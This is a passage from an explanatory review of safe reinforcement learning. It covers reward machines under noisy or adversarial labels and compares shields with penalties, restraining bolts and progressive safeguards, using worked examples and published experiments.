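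The formula also makes it hard to correct an earlier mistake. Suppose the delivery robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to "carrying", and a camera then shows that its tray is empty. In the reward machine, only the label "at the desk" leads from "carrying" to "empty-handed", so the update cannot use the image to lower the probability of "carrying" without treating the robot as being at the desk.

The third method avoids both problems by estimating the probabilities of the machine states directly from the whole history. Li and colleagues trained a neural network with memory to do this, using recorded runs for which they knew the true machine states. They prove that only this method can represent the correct probabilities in every partially observable environment, if the estimator is good enough.

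In a driving experiment, the agent had to collect a package and was penalised for running a red light, but it could not see the light when reversing. The light was red less than half the time, so an agent that accepted the most likely label assumed it had not run a red light and learned to reverse through the junction. Agents using either probabilistic method waited for a green light.

In a kitchen task, each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent could check only by going into the kitchen. At every step, the independent update raised the agent's estimate of the probability that a chore was done, so the agent stayed outside until it was almost certain that no work remained. The agent that accepted the most likely label went in and did the chores, but only because a one-in-three chance of being done made "not done" the most likely label for each chore.

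The third method did well in all four test environments and performed almost as well as an agent that received the true labels. A standard agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. But the method needs training data for each new machine, and some of the machine's transitions may be too rare to learn. The first two methods can use a general-purpose model instead. On recorded runs of the driving task, GPT-4o identified the events from images nearly as well as a network trained for the purpose.

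### Learning a reward machine from noisy labels

The methods for learning reward machines described earlier need clean traces. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the machine from unreliable labels while the agent is training. Their method, Prob-IRM, first converts each sensor reading into a probability. This step matters because even a good sensor can be misleading about rare events. In an office grid with 108 cells, 2 of which contain coffee machines, a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time reports coffee. The probability that coffee is really there is

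(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Prob-IRM uses these probabilities to generate ten possible clean traces for each recorded run. A logic program then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them. Each unexplained trace adds a penalty, which is larger for traces that occur often, so the program can ignore a rare trace that was probably caused by a sensor error. To preserve rare but real behaviour, Prob-IRM adds examples from the previous machine. It searches for a new machine when the estimated machine states at the end of recent runs differ too much from the actual outcomes. Parac and colleagues assume that these outcomes are always known, for instance because a person checks whether the robot has completed its task.

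Most of the experiments varied the reliability of one or two important sensors, whose detections were correct 100, 90 or 80 percent of the time. Prob-IRM solved two of three office tasks at every level and did about as well as a method with a correct, handwritten machine. In the third, which required visiting four places in order, it succeeded at 100 and 90 percent but succeeded less consistently at 80. It also solved three tasks in a continuous world of moving balls. An earlier method that learns machines without allowing for noise worked in most of these tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with unreliable ones.

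With sensors that were right 80 percent of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse on four and very badly on five. A learner needs some traces without errors, and these become rare as the number of events grows. Even if only five detections could go wrong, all five would be right in about 33 percent of runs (0.8⁵).

When every sensor in the coffee task was unreliable, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. False readings gave the handwritten machine a small chance of moving to its final state at each step, and over a long run these chances added up. The learned machine was slower to reach that state.

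Prob-IRM updates its probabilities with the same formula as Li and colleagues' second method, so errors that repeat in the same place could skew them too. In one test, the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers. Agents with learned machines and agents with handwritten ones both ended up with suboptimal policies. Repeated errors may be part of the reason, since a classifier tends to make the same mistake whenever it receives the same input.

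### Deliberate tampering

An attacker can choose which labels to falsify and when. In his master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) studies "blinding attacks" on fully trained agents that use reward machines. Some add random noise to the labels, while others target particular events or transitions ("edges") of the machine. He also compares strategies for timing an attack and tests the attacks in three partially observable environments. Li and colleagues cite related experiments by Nodari and Federico Cerutti as evidence that existing reward-machine algorithms are "brittle" when labels are noisy.

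Hiding a single event can make the delivery robot fail. If an attacker removes "at the pickup" from every label, the reward machine never leaves the state "empty-handed". The trained robot has learned to go to cell 0 in that state, so it stays with the parcels and never makes a delivery, although its movements and policy are intact.

Methods for random noise offer limited protection against tampering. Parac and colleagues assume a fixed error rate for each sensor, but an attacker could leave nearly all readings correct and falsify only the one that matters. A belief-support shield makes no assumption about how often errors occur. If its model allows position readings to be off by one cell, the safety rule holds even if an attacker chooses every error within that limit. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can report any cell at any time.

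### Which errors cost safety

The effects of a wrong label depend on which part of the system uses it. The last row of the table assumes the extra rule from the section on the full cycle, which allows a move to end at the desk only if the robot was already carrying a parcel.

| Wrong label | Result | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| "at the pickup" in cell 1 | a reward without a delivery | the task |
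| no "at the desk" at the desk | a delivery without a reward | the task |
| cell 1 read as cell 2 | the shield blocks a harmless move | the task |
| cell 2 read as cell 1 | the shield allows "right", with a one-in-ten risk of a fall | safety |
| "at the pickup" in cell 1, with the additional rule | the shield lets an empty-handed robot move towards the desk | safety |

With the original rule, an attacker who controls only the reward machine's labels can make the robot useless but cannot make it fall, because the shield's guarantee does not depend on rewards. The additional rule removes this protection if the shield and the reward machine use the same scanner. This holds whether the shield reads u or keeps its own record of the parcel, because a false label changes both.

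Separate sensors would help here, by the definitions of the two machines. The reward machine could use the scanner, while the shield used a scale under the robot's tray. A sticker on the wall would then affect only the reward. The shield would still depend on the scale, so the designers could have it treat the robot as carrying a parcel only if both sensors detect one. If each sensor gives a false positive one time in a hundred and their errors are independent, both will give a false positive together one time in ten thousand. If each also misses a real parcel one time in a hundred, the shield would wrongly block about 2 percent of loaded robots. These figures would not hold if the sensors share a weakness, such as a common power supply or a network connection that an attacker can control.

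## Blocking unsafe actions compared with penalising them

A reward machine can already detect many violations, because it reads labels and keeps track of what has happened. The robot's machine reads the label "in the stairwell" after every fall. The designers could penalise that label and drop the shield and its model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists three main ways to make reinforcement learning safer: shaping the reward so that the agent prefers safe actions, adding a second function for costs, and shielding.

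### How large the penalty has to be

The designers penalise falls by adding a terminal state, "fallen", to the reward machine. Any label that contains "in the stairwell" moves the machine to this state and gives a reward of −P.

Suppose again that the robot is in cell 2 with a parcel and has one delivery to make, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Moving right immediately has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.1P, while the safe route through cell 1 is still worth about 0.33. The safe route is better only if the penalty P is greater than about 5.7. A penalty of 1, as large as the reward for the delivery, lowers the value of moving right to 0.8 and does not change the robot's behaviour.

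The necessary penalty varies a great deal with the numbers in the task:

| Discount factor | Chance of a slide | Penalty above which the safe route is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 94.5 |

The penalty needs to be larger when slides are rarer, partly because a fall then has less effect on the average and partly because the safe route itself depends on a slide. Designers need the probability of a slide to calculate the penalty, just as they do for a probabilistic shield. An adversarial shield blocks the move in all three cases without that probability.

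Designers who don't know the probabilities could choose a huge penalty, such as 1,000, but this can stop the agent from doing its task. SARSA, for example, estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random exploration. If the agent explores one time in ten, it picks "right" at random in one of every 30 decisions in cell 2, and one in ten of those moves ends in a fall. The average penalty per decision there is 1,000/300, or about 3.3, which is more than the reward for a delivery. The agent learns to keep away from cell 2, so it makes hardly any deliveries. Q-learning avoids this problem because it updates its estimates as if the agent will choose the best action next.

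### Why a penalty guarantees nothing during training

A penalty changes the agent's estimates only after a violation. In cell 2, nine out of ten moves to the right succeed, so the estimate for "right" may rise close to 1 before the first fall. With a penalty of 6 and a learning rate of 0.5, a single fall lowers it to about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5. The agent then starts to prefer "left", but the robot has already fallen down the stairs.

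The agent also has to learn that "right" is dangerous at the desk, and with a table of estimates it can learn this only by trying the action. Counterfactual updates help a little, because a fall with a parcel also updates the estimate for an empty-handed robot in the same cell, so the agent doesn't have to fall once for each state of the reward machine. But Q-learning is proven to find an optimal policy only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including "right" at the desk.

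*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a trained agent may still choose unsafe actions after it has stopped exploring. The penalty may be too small, or the agent may have too little experience of some states to estimate them correctly.

### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a component that adds rewards when an agent follows certain rules. It is named after a science fiction device that owners attach to a robot to limit what it does. The bolt has its own sensors because the people who write the rules may not be the people who built the agent.

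One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party, much like the one in the masking experiment described earlier. The robot can't recognise individual guests or remember what they have received, but the bolt can identify each guest and tell their age and what they have already had. The bolt's rule is that every guest must get exactly one drink and one snack, and minors must not get alcohol.

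A bolt consists of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a rule in temporal logic for finite runs and rᵢ is a reward. Software turns each rule into a finite automaton that reads the bolt's own labels. At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ

where the sum includes every rule whose automaton is in an accepting state after the step. The agent sees the states of these automata but not the sensor readings behind them. By the definitions used here, a restraining bolt is a second reward machine with its own labelling function.

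De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the automata's states alone. The proof relies on the next step being predictable from these states and the action, without the bolt's current readings. This condition might fail if a child moved between tables and only the bolt could detect where the child was sitting. In the party experiment, the guests stayed at tables whose positions were known beforehand.

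The experiments used n-step SARSA, a version of SARSA that looks several steps ahead, in simulated environments. In the video game Breakout, the agent had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could move and shoot trained for five minutes, and one that could only move trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall. In another experiment, a robot had to visit coloured cells on a 5-by-7 grid in a given order. The serving robot, at a party with two guests, took about one minute to find a policy that followed the rules.

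These results show that agents can learn to follow such rules, but not how often they break them during training. The curves show average rewards and the scores of the best policies so far. The researchers also chose training times so that the agent would always find a policy that followed the rules. They say that their method does not guarantee obedience during training or afterwards, because a bolt can require things that the agent cannot do. In the masking experiment, agents that received extra rewards for following the rules still broke them many times.

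### Progressive safeguards

*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) uses penalties and starts with the strictest rules. A safeguard is a finite-state machine that reads labels. If it enters a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the safety rule, the agent receives a penalty, r_N. Otherwise the agent receives the environment's ordinary reward, r_M. A general reward machine, whose output can be a reward function, can express the same reward scheme.

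In the gridworld, which is based on the game Minecraft, the first safeguards forbid any contact with lava or with a monster called a creeper. A later one allows contact with lava once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could have built a bridge. The last one also allows contact with the creeper once the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smithing table, where it could have made a sword.

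When the agent reaches a machine state u for the first time, it does not start from zero. It takes its first estimates from the k states that come before u in the machine:

Q(s, u, a) = (1/k) Σ Γ^{i−1} Q(s, u_{−i}, a)

Here u_{−i} is the state i steps back, the sum runs from i = 1 to k, and Γ, which is at most 1, gives less weight to states further back. Suppose the estimates for stepping into lava are −10 in the last state and −8 in the state before it. With Γ = 0.5, the new estimate is ½ × (−10 + 0.5 × (−8)) = −7, so the agent avoids lava from the start of the new stage. If lava has become safe by then, the agent has to unlearn this avoidance.

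Omi and colleagues state a theorem that the optimal policy maximises the probability of staying safe whenever r_N is less than r_M. Their proof gives every step of a safe run the same ordinary reward, which is a strong restriction. In the corridor, ordinary rewards are 0 or 1, so a penalty of 0.1 for every step after a fall meets the stated condition. With a discount factor of 0.9, those penalties add up to 1, so moving right in cell 2 is worth 0.8 and the optimal policy still takes the risk. Even where the theorem holds, it describes only the optimal policy, not how the agent behaves while learning.

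The researchers compared progressive safeguards with ordinary reinforcement learning, with a method that also penalises states shortly before a violation, and with training on the final safeguard alone. They ran each experiment ten times. In the gridworld, where 5 percent of moves went in a random direction, progressive safeguards earned about as much as ordinary learning with far fewer violations. Training on the final safeguard alone led to lower returns and more violations. Ordinary learning and the penalty method caused orders of magnitude more violations, so the researchers left them out of the graph.

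In ViZDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom, the agent saw only raw video. It had to pick up protective equipment before touching lava, and a weapon as well before facing an enemy. Agents trained with progressive safeguards earned as much reward as those trained with ordinary learning, and committed the fewest violations of any method tested. Increasing the penalty reduced violations during training without changing the final reward, so large penalties do not always interfere with the task. But the agents still committed some violations in both games.

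A third test trained the language model GPT-2 to recognise unsafe network settings in Python code. The model received a reward of 10 for an answer that agreed with the current rules and −10 for one that did not, and the rules became more detailed in three stages. A model trained only on the most detailed rules failed to earn a meaningful reward. Because no answer in this test could cause harm, the result shows the value of adding detail gradually rather than a gain in safety.

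### What these designs gain

Restraining bolts and progressive safeguards need no transition model. Their designers have to write rules and detect the relevant events, but don't have to list the outcomes of each action. This is why Omi and colleagues could apply their method to raw video and to a language model, where a complete transition model would be very hard to write. De Giacomo and colleagues train their agents in a simulator, but it only has to produce one outcome at a time.

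Penalties also let the agent weigh a small risk against a large benefit. The absolute shield cuts the robot's expected return in cell 2 by more than half, whereas a moderate penalty would let the agent choose whether to take the risk. If the designers change the rules, they can edit the machine without any synthesis, although the agent then has to learn again.

The disadvantage is that the reward machine reacts only to what has already happened. If the agent closes the water tank's valve at 3 litres, for instance, the penalty may arrive up to three seconds later, and the agent has to learn that closing the valve was the mistake. A shield would prevent the agent from closing the valve at that point.

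### Direct comparisons

Several experiments compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one that also loses reward for violations.

| Environment | Algorithm | Runs | Risk allowed by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| drone with a hostile second drone | PPO | 5 | 0 |
| drone in wind | PPO | not stated | 0, 0.03 or 0.05 |
| slippery ground beside lava | PPO | 5 | 0.001 or 0.01 |
| grid with a patrolling adversary | PPO | 5 | 0 |
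| 9-by-9 grid with bombs | Q-learning | not stated | 0 |

Könighofer and colleagues published the two drone experiments in November 2025. In the first, described earlier, the agent lost reward for collisions and a little for every step, but it still learned far more slowly without a shield than with one. The researchers explain that avoiding the second drone was the hard part. The shield handled this, so the agent only had to learn the route.

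In the second experiment, the agent's drone flew alone, and the wind could blow it into a building. Each cell of the grid had its own wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5 percent. The shield looked 20 steps ahead. The lower its threshold, the fewer collisions occurred during training.

The drones also learned different routes. Without a shield, the agent took the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings, even though it lost reward for crashing. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around them.

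The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent allowed no risk. The unshielded agent could have flown the same routes, so its lower reward suggests that it had settled on a poor policy and that a small penalty was not its only problem.

In June 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reported two tests of TempestPy in MiniGridSafe environments. On slippery ground, the agent had a 10 percent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the slope of the tile. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into lava. Despite this penalty, the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training.

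The adversary test used the same reward and penalty, plus a deduction of 0.01 per step. Only the shielded agent learned to avoid the adversary. Despite the penalty, the unshielded agent remained unsafe and its reward stayed low.

These four experiments gave shielded and unshielded agents the same or similar rewards, including the penalties, so they compare a penalty alone with a penalty plus a shield. In the lava test, the penalty was only as large as the reward for the goal, and in the corridor a penalty of that size would not deter the robot at all. A larger penalty might have reduced falls, as it did for Omi and colleagues. None of these experiments included a restraining bolt or progressive safeguards.

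In a 2018 conference paper, Alshiekh and colleagues tested a large penalty for each unsafe action. In their 9-by-9 grid, an unshielded agent with this penalty never reached the maximum score. An unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty reached it, and so did a shielded agent that proposed three actions at a time and lost reward for blocked proposals. The shielded agent also learned faster. In their driving experiment, each crash brought a penalty and a restart, but the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended.

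### Whether shields slow learning

According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield can slow learning because unsafe states may contain useful information. An agent that has experienced a few crashes may understand its task better and generalise to new situations. A strict shield can also prevent the agent from learning the best policy, and a post-shield that repeatedly replaces the agent's actions can make exploration less effective.

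In the corridor, the absolute shield keeps an untrained robot out of the stairwell but greatly delays its first reward. The untrained robot chooses among its available actions at random. Starting from cell 0 with a parcel and no shield, it takes about 15 steps on average to reach either the desk or the stairwell, and 92 percent of its attempts end at the desk. With the shield, it always reaches the desk, but this takes about 83 steps because it has to wait for a slide from cell 1.

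On the way back from the desk, however, an unshielded robot that acts at random has only a 23 percent chance of reaching cell 0 before it falls. A shielded robot always gets back eventually and can try another delivery. If each fall ends the training episode, the shielded robot gains far more experience of the whole task.

This may explain why shields usually help when accidents end most episodes early. Könighofer and colleagues say that the benefit is especially large when rewards are rare, because the agent spends more time in states from which it can still earn one. The maze of traps described earlier, the first drone experiment and both MiniGridSafe tests fit this explanation.

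Other results are less favourable to shielding. In Seaquest, the shield barely changed the agent's score. With a threshold of 0, the drone in the wind took a longer route and earned a lower reward than it did with looser shields. A shield with a learned model also lowered the success rate in the grid with a randomly moving robot. A shield may offer no advantage in speed where there is little danger to avoid or where it blocks useful actions.

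Designers can reduce this drawback by allowing some risk, as in the drone experiment. Könighofer and colleagues suggest starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it as the agent becomes more skilful. The proof of convergence then applies only after the threshold stops changing.

### Whether the agent comes to depend on the shield

An agent may not learn to avoid accidents if a shield prevents it from ever having one. In the corridor, the pre-shield always blocks "right" in cell 2, so the robot's estimate for that action keeps its starting value, which the designers chose for an unrelated reason. The robot's behaviour after the shield is removed then depends on that value. If all estimates start at 0, the robot will probably not move right, because the safe route has a positive estimate. If they start at 1, "right" will have the highest estimate.

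Alshiekh and colleagues accept the agent's dependence on the shield and require the shield to stay in place after training. The shield provides the guarantee, so the agent does not need to learn the rule as well. An absolute shield over a small model also needs little computation during a run, because the software only has to look up the allowed actions.

The objection is stronger if the shield might fail or the robot has to work somewhere the model does not cover. In the experiments described earlier that removed the shield, agents trained with one were less safe in Snake than agents trained without one, but safer in the tests with hidden states.

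A penalised agent stores what it has learned in its policy, so it has no separate component that can fail. But it learns to avoid only the dangers it has experienced and others very similar to them, and it may perform badly if the environment changes. A shield can respond to a change as soon as the designers correct its model.

### Small simulations with exact models

Most of these comparisons give the shield the advantage of a model that closely matches the environment. MiniGridSafe generates the model from the same definition as the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues also gave the shields in both their grids a precise model. Nobody can automatically generate a model of a real corridor, where floors are worn and people leave boxes in the way.

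One reply is that the model does not have to be exact, as long as it includes every possible event that matters for safety. In the driving experiment, the shield prevented every crash even though its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the shield used the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, while the agent learned from the full image. But in both cases the shield received error-free inputs from the simulator, which no camera on a real vehicle could provide.

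Shielding is also limited by the size of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need many more. Researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently moved on to robotics and autonomous driving, which Könighofer and colleagues describe as first steps. The tests with learned models and unreliable sensors in earlier sections are closer to real conditions, and in those tests shields reduced violations in many cases but did not always prevent them.

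The evidence for penalties has the same weakness, because De Giacomo et al. and Omi et al. also worked with games and simulations. Penalties need no model, but the agent has to commit violations to learn from them, and these are expensive on a physical robot. Training in a simulator avoids this expense, but the result again depends on how well the simulator matches reality.

### Using a shield and a penalty together

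Designers can also combine a shield with a penalty, which is most clearly useful when the shield permits some risk. With a threshold of 0.1, the corridor shield blocks "right" at the desk but allows it in cell 2. Without a penalty, nothing discourages the robot from taking this risk on every delivery. A penalty of 6 for a fall makes the safe route the better choice for a single delivery. The designers can set the penalty according to how bad a fall would be for them, since the shield blocks the most dangerous moves whatever the penalty is.

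If the shield has calculated the risk of each action, the agent can learn about the danger without an accident. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the reward for risky actions or raising it for actions that are very likely to be safe. In the corridor, the software could subtract 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 each time the robot moves right in cell 2, instead of subtracting 6 after a fall. The average penalty is the same, but the agent receives one on every attempt.

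Under an absolute shield, the penalty for a violation never applies as long as the shield's assumptions hold, but it can still be useful in case they fail. For example, if the designers left the slide in cell 2 out of the model, the shield would allow the move. A penalised agent can learn from its first fall to avoid that move, which it would keep choosing if it lost nothing by falling.

A penalty also suits rules whose violations can be detected but not predicted, because nobody has a model for them. The designers can shield the robot from the stairwell, where they know how it moves, and use the reward machine to penalise it for blocking people's way. The agent will sometimes block people while it learns, so this approach works only if those violations are tolerable.

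Penalising an agent for proposing actions that the shield blocks is harder to justify. In the experiments described earlier, such penalties sometimes kept agents from the best path and did not make it safe to remove the shield. If the shield will stay in place, the agent does not need these penalties.
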